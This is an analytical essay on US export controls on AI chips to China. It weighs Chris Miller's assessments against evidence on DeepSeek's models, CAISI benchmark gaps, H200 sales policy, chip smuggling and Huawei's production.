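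Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a position between the two camps. She told Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2025) that she had "mixed feelings" about the controls and that their wisdom was an open question. But she opposed lifting them because much of the harm to the United States was already done. The controls had alerted China to the importance of chips and given foreign suppliers a reason to avoid American parts. This is a good argument about those harms, since lifting the controls would not undo them, but it doesn't apply to lost sales, which Nvidia could start to recover as soon as the government let it.

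### Where Miller stood

Miller agreed with Allen and Amodei that the headline cost figure was misleading and that DeepSeek's progress was unsurprising. In the February EconoFact interview, he said none of the capabilities that appeared in January were a surprise given what the company had shown before. Allen and Amodei instead pointed to the general trend towards cheaper AI.

Miller leaned towards the defenders on whether efficiency could replace chips. His view that engineers would always find uses for extra compute is close to Amodei's argument that developers reinvest their savings. But Miller did not share their confidence about trends. Allen compared progress in AI to Moore's Law, the decades-long pattern of improvement in chips, and said the overall pace of AI progress was easier to forecast than where it would come from. Miller had declined in December to extend that pattern to algorithms.

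That disagreement weakens both the claim that V3 was merely on trend and any forecast of how long an American lead will last. It does not affect the example of the two laboratories, in which the larger one can copy a threefold gain whether or not anyone predicted it. That example depends more on how easily others can copy an algorithmic improvement, a question Miller raised that remains unanswered.

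Miller did not discuss the claim that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient, but his doubts about the shortage bear on it and pose a problem for both sides. If chips were cheap to rent in China in 2024, Villasenor and Zhang were probably wrong that a general shortage drove Chinese engineers to economise, and the controls were not yet holding back Chinese AI as much as their defenders hoped. Heim himself told Miller that there was no solid evidence yet on whether China could barely meet its own demand for chips.

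Liang's remark is the best evidence against Miller's doubts, though Liang and Miller could both be right if the shortage was only of large clusters. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that DeepSeek limited its free users in November 2026 to save compute, which would also fit a shortage at the company.

Miller had taken the argument about lost sales seriously since the first chip controls, when he noted that Chinese purchases helped fund American chip firms. He raised a related problem in the December 2024 conversation while discussing the Middle East. If the AI business rewards size, American companies need to expand abroad quickly, and Miller asked whether that meant relaxing controls on infrastructure. He called the balance "delicate" and did not say where it lay. He later sided with the defenders of the controls on sales to China,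 in a December 2025 article about the risks of giving the country advanced chips. His speakers' bureau summarised the article in *Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard*.

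## What Miller concluded later, and what the evidence shows

Miller first judged the controls in July 2025, in the AI Frontiers essay that also recounts their history. He assessed them by how many advanced chips China can make, how good its AI models are, and how much AI infrastructure it supplies to other countries. He thought the controls had succeeded on chipmaking and on infrastructure abroad, but had not held back Chinese models much.

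### Chips from Huawei, Nvidia and TSMC

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had recently told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about five times as many downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. Until 2024, Huawei also worked with a shell company that illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan, so Miller called that company, rather than any Chinese factory, Huawei's largest supplier.

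These figures are good evidence that the limits on chipmaking tools worked, because Huawei would not have needed to deceive TSMC if SMIC could have made enough chips. They also show that the limits on chips let far too many through. At its 2025 rate of production, Huawei would need ten years to make as many chips as it got from TSMC.

To estimate how far the tool controls had held China back, Miller imagined that the Dutch government had allowed the 2019 EUV sale. SMIC would probably have bought many more of the machines, and the Chinese government would have added public money. Miller thought SMIC would then have made more advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or anyone else except TSMC. Western companies would have expected lower profits and invested less, as they already have in older kinds of chips, for which China can buy the tools. China would also have been closer to making its own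 high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its leading memory maker, CXMT, cannot buy EUV machines either, and Huawei buys or smuggles most of its HBM from abroad.

Each step of this argument is less certain than the one before. According to Miller, SMIC was no closer to TSMC before the American campaign than after it, which suggests it was not about to overtake Samsung and Intel. Still, SMIC could have made AI chips in large numbers without catching up with TSMC, and EUV machines would have made that much easier.

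Huawei supplied little infrastructure abroad, largely because the shortage of Chinese chips left it few to export. Miller found only one example, a deal to install 3,000 of its Ascend chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. He also attributed Huawei's absence to Nvidia's better chips and software, so the controls were not the only reason.

### Capable models and idle chips

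When asked whether the limits on chips had hindered the capability of Chinese models, Miller answered "not really." He saw no significant gap between Chinese and American models on published benchmarks, and concluded that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in China. He thought the gap might grow over the next year or two as American companies built far larger clusters, although it had narrowed over the previous three years.

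Miller was unsure how much the controls had limited inference. DeepSeek had restricted access after R1, presumably because it lacked chips, and Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent Cloud, had suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI. Yet the media reported that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle. Many medium-sized data centres were too unreliable to serve AI models at scale, and state-owned companies had often managed theirs very poorly. Miller wondered whether the controls had added to the waste by convincing China's leaders that AI data centres were important, so that state companies bought chips for political reasons, but he called the evidence for this weak.

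Idle chips would help explain the low rental prices that had puzzled Miller in December 2024. If most spare chips sat in small, badly run data centres, they could be cheap to rent but useless to DeepSeek, which needed large, reliable clusters. In that case, the controls caused only part of the shortage, and bad management caused the rest.

### The January 2026 article and DeepSeek's paper

Six months later Miller was more confident about the American lead. In *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later*, written for Barron's in January 2026, he said that US companies led on chips, model quality and sales. He argued that better AI still required more chips, because developers had added reasoning on top of ever larger training runs. He cited Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as evidence that those runs still paid off. On sales, he cited a study by OpenRouter, a service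 that gives developers access to many models. Closed models, which users can reach only through their developer, had kept about 75% of usage since DeepSeek's launch. Chinese models had mostly taken customers from other open models, which anyone can download. Miller acknowledged that usage data was sparse.

His most striking evidence came from DeepSeek, whose engineers wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that a "distinct divergence" had emerged, with closed models improving faster than open ones. They did not mention countries, but the open developers they cited were all Chinese and the closed ones all American, so Miller could fairly read this as a comparison between China and the United States.

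Miller went further than the paper in explaining the gap. He attributed at least part of it to "lower training FLOPs," meaning fewer computing operations during training, and took that to mean fewer chips. The engineers blamed fewer training operations only for V3.2's narrower knowledge of the world. They attributed the gap on complex tasks to an inefficient method of handling long texts, too little computation spent on post-training, and models' weakness at following instructions when working as agents. More post-training takes chips too, but the engineers treated it as a matter of how developers allocated their resources. They raised their own post-training budget to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and reported that V3.2 then performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning.

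The paper's section on V3.2-Speciale, a second version that DeepSeek allowed to reason for longer, has better evidence of scarce compute. Speciale almost matched Gemini 3 Pro on a programming benchmark but used 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. Because Speciale was slow and expensive to run, DeepSeek trained the standard V3.2 to write shorter answers, giving up some accuracy. Any company might make that choice, but DeepSeek was still serving users on H800s two years after Washington had banned their sale.

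### Whether the two verdicts conflict

In July Miller saw no significant difference in capability, but in January he wrote that American companies led "by every available metric." New American models had come out in the meantime, and DeepSeek's engineers said the divergence had begun in the previous few months. Still, Miller's July assessment was probably too generous even at the time.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has measured the gap repeatedly. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST published in 2025, CAISI found that the company's models trailed the best American ones. It reached the same conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot AI released it that November. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged by about eight months and said that American models had tended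 to lead by roughly that much. In January 2025, Amodei had compared V3 with American models that were seven to ten months old. The methods differ, but the lag in months seems to have hardly changed.

CAISI's results also show how Miller could have missed it:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
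| Abstract reasoning, non-public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, non-public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 does well on familiar public tests and much worse on tests that its developers could not have seen. Miller relied on published benchmarks in July, and those make Chinese models look closer to the best models than they are. DeepSeek's engineers estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that their model trailed the best closed ones by only three to six months on reasoning. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

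A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. CAISI rated V4 at 800 points, similar to GPT-5. It rated GPT-5.5, the result of eight more months of American progress, at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4's.

Miller's verdicts on the controls themselves are easier to reconcile. In a February 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, he suggested that without past controls China might already be a global leader in AI, as Regan (2026) reports in *Chips and Chokepoints*. This is compatible with his July phrase "not seriously slowed," which was about limits on chips. The limits on tools began earlier, and if SMIC had been buying EUV machines since 2019, Chinese developers might now have a large domestic supply of chips. The February claim does, however, depend on Miller's guess about SMIC.

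V4 also suggests why limits on chips have had so little effect on model quality. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses per token times the number of training tokens. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about three times as much computation as V3's. DeepSeek would have needed many more chips for experiments and for serving users, but at the same efficiency it could have done the main training run in a little over five months on the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, which it already had in 2024.

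### Selling the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration banned H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for a 15% fee. Miller and Heim discussed the decision in August in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, including why China was talking as if it did not want the chip, according to ChinaTalk's description of the episode. CNAS's *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025) cites an article Miller wrote that month about China's own concerns. In his July essay, he had treated Chinese demand for H20s as a sign that China still depended on American hardware. Selling China the H20, an inference chip, would also relieve the one shortage he thought the controls might have caused.

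Miller was more definite about the H200, a much stronger chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy in exchange for a 25% cut. In PBS News Hour's *U.S. plan to sell advanced AI chips to China raises concerns* (2025), he was asked about the argument that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip. He replied that it was still far better than anything China could get at scale. He expected China to make less than 5% of the world's AI chips in 2026. He said selling it H200s would "almost certainly enhance China's A.I. capabilities," and he saw risks in military uses and in the political influence of whichever country's companies lead.

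If withholding chips had not seriously slowed Chinese models, it is not obvious that selling chips to Chinese developers would help them much, and Miller did not address this. The developers had probably been making do with H800s, H20s and smuggled chips, and a large legal supply of H200s would probably let them train bigger models and serve more people.

Miller (2025) also made a commercial argument the next day in the Washington Post, in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*. Chip controls hurt Nvidia but help American cloud companies, because their Chinese competitors have less to offer. Cloud companies often earn margins above 25%, so the government's fee might not make up for the business they lose. Microsoft and Amazon had backed a bill to restrict the sales. The argument applies only where American and Chinese cloud companies compete for the same customers, so it is stronger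 for sales that support Chinese expansion abroad than for chips that serve users in China.

As of December 2026, Washington permits H200 sales to China but is closing other routes to advanced chips. The Commerce Department approves H200 licences case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*, and one condition caps exports at 50% of the volume sold to American customers. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China has approved some H200 imports but limits them to protect its push for self-reliance. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds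 write in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, that Beijing is still trying to do without American chips.

### Smuggling and Chinese production in 2026

Miller wrote in July 2025 that officials were enforcing the controls much less effectively than most observers expected. Later cases were larger than those he knew of at the time. A US indictment described a $2.5 billion scheme involving Supermicro servers, in which smugglers relabelled shipments in a rented warehouse. Investigators also looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a December commentary, values the restricted Nvidia chips now in China at $10 billion, the amount Amodei had thought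 smugglers could hardly hide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company had broken no trade laws.

With that much leakage, the eight-month lag is weak evidence of what strict controls would do. It does show what the actual policy, with its poor enforcement, achieved.

Miller's first test, on domestic production, still looks sound. A 2026 Asia Society commentary in favour of tight controls estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. Huawei's total output is harder to establish, and the analyst Chris McGuire called it a subject of "fierce debate" in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

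Zhipu, a Chinese developer, provides more evidence of a shortage of computing power for inference. After releasing its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, it had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number. But in the February lecture Miller said the largest American companies were also struggling to get enough computing power, so rationing alone does not show how much of the Chinese shortage comes from the export controls.

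### The critics' best evidence

The strongest evidence against Miller's later view is that Chinese developers have begun to train good models without Nvidia's chips. Zhipu's GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips and had coding abilities similar to those of American models, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). The jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 has since disproved the commentary's wider argument, that AI progress had hit a wall and the controls had therefore lost their purpose, but the GLM-5 example does not depend on that argument. If Chinese companies can train good models on Huawei's hardware, American limits on chips matter only as long as Huawei cannot make enough chips.

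DeepSeek is moving in the same direction. Its engineers tested one of V4's main techniques, which keeps chips computing while they exchange data, on both Nvidia and Huawei processors. Those tests do not show which chips trained the model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend machines, although post-training is usually a much smaller job than pre-training.

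V4 also needs far less hardware for inference. On a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro does 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did and uses 10% as much memory for its key-value cache, which stores data from the text it has already processed. That weakens the American limits on HBM, which were meant to make inference difficult. CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven tests.

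In Kuo (2025), *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, Paul Triolo discussed reported Chinese breakthroughs in EUV machines. Triolo is a consultant who wants to lift the controls on memory chips and limit the rest to the most advanced products. A Chinese EUV machine would threaten Miller's most successful test only once SMIC could use it to make chips in large numbers.

How much all this matters depends on how fast Chinese production grows, and on whether the controls speed it up. Goujon and Reynolds estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use:

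| US policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls and withdraw H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the larger lead in either column, which supports Miller. But if the critics are right that strict controls would make Chinese production grow quickly, the choice is between selling chips while Chinese production grows slowly and withholding them while it grows quickly. The American lead is fivefold in both cases, so the United States would give up the revenue without gaining a larger lead. The Asia Society commentary disputes the claim that controls would cause the faster growth, noting that China has been spending heavily on chip self-sufficiency since 2014, long before the controls.
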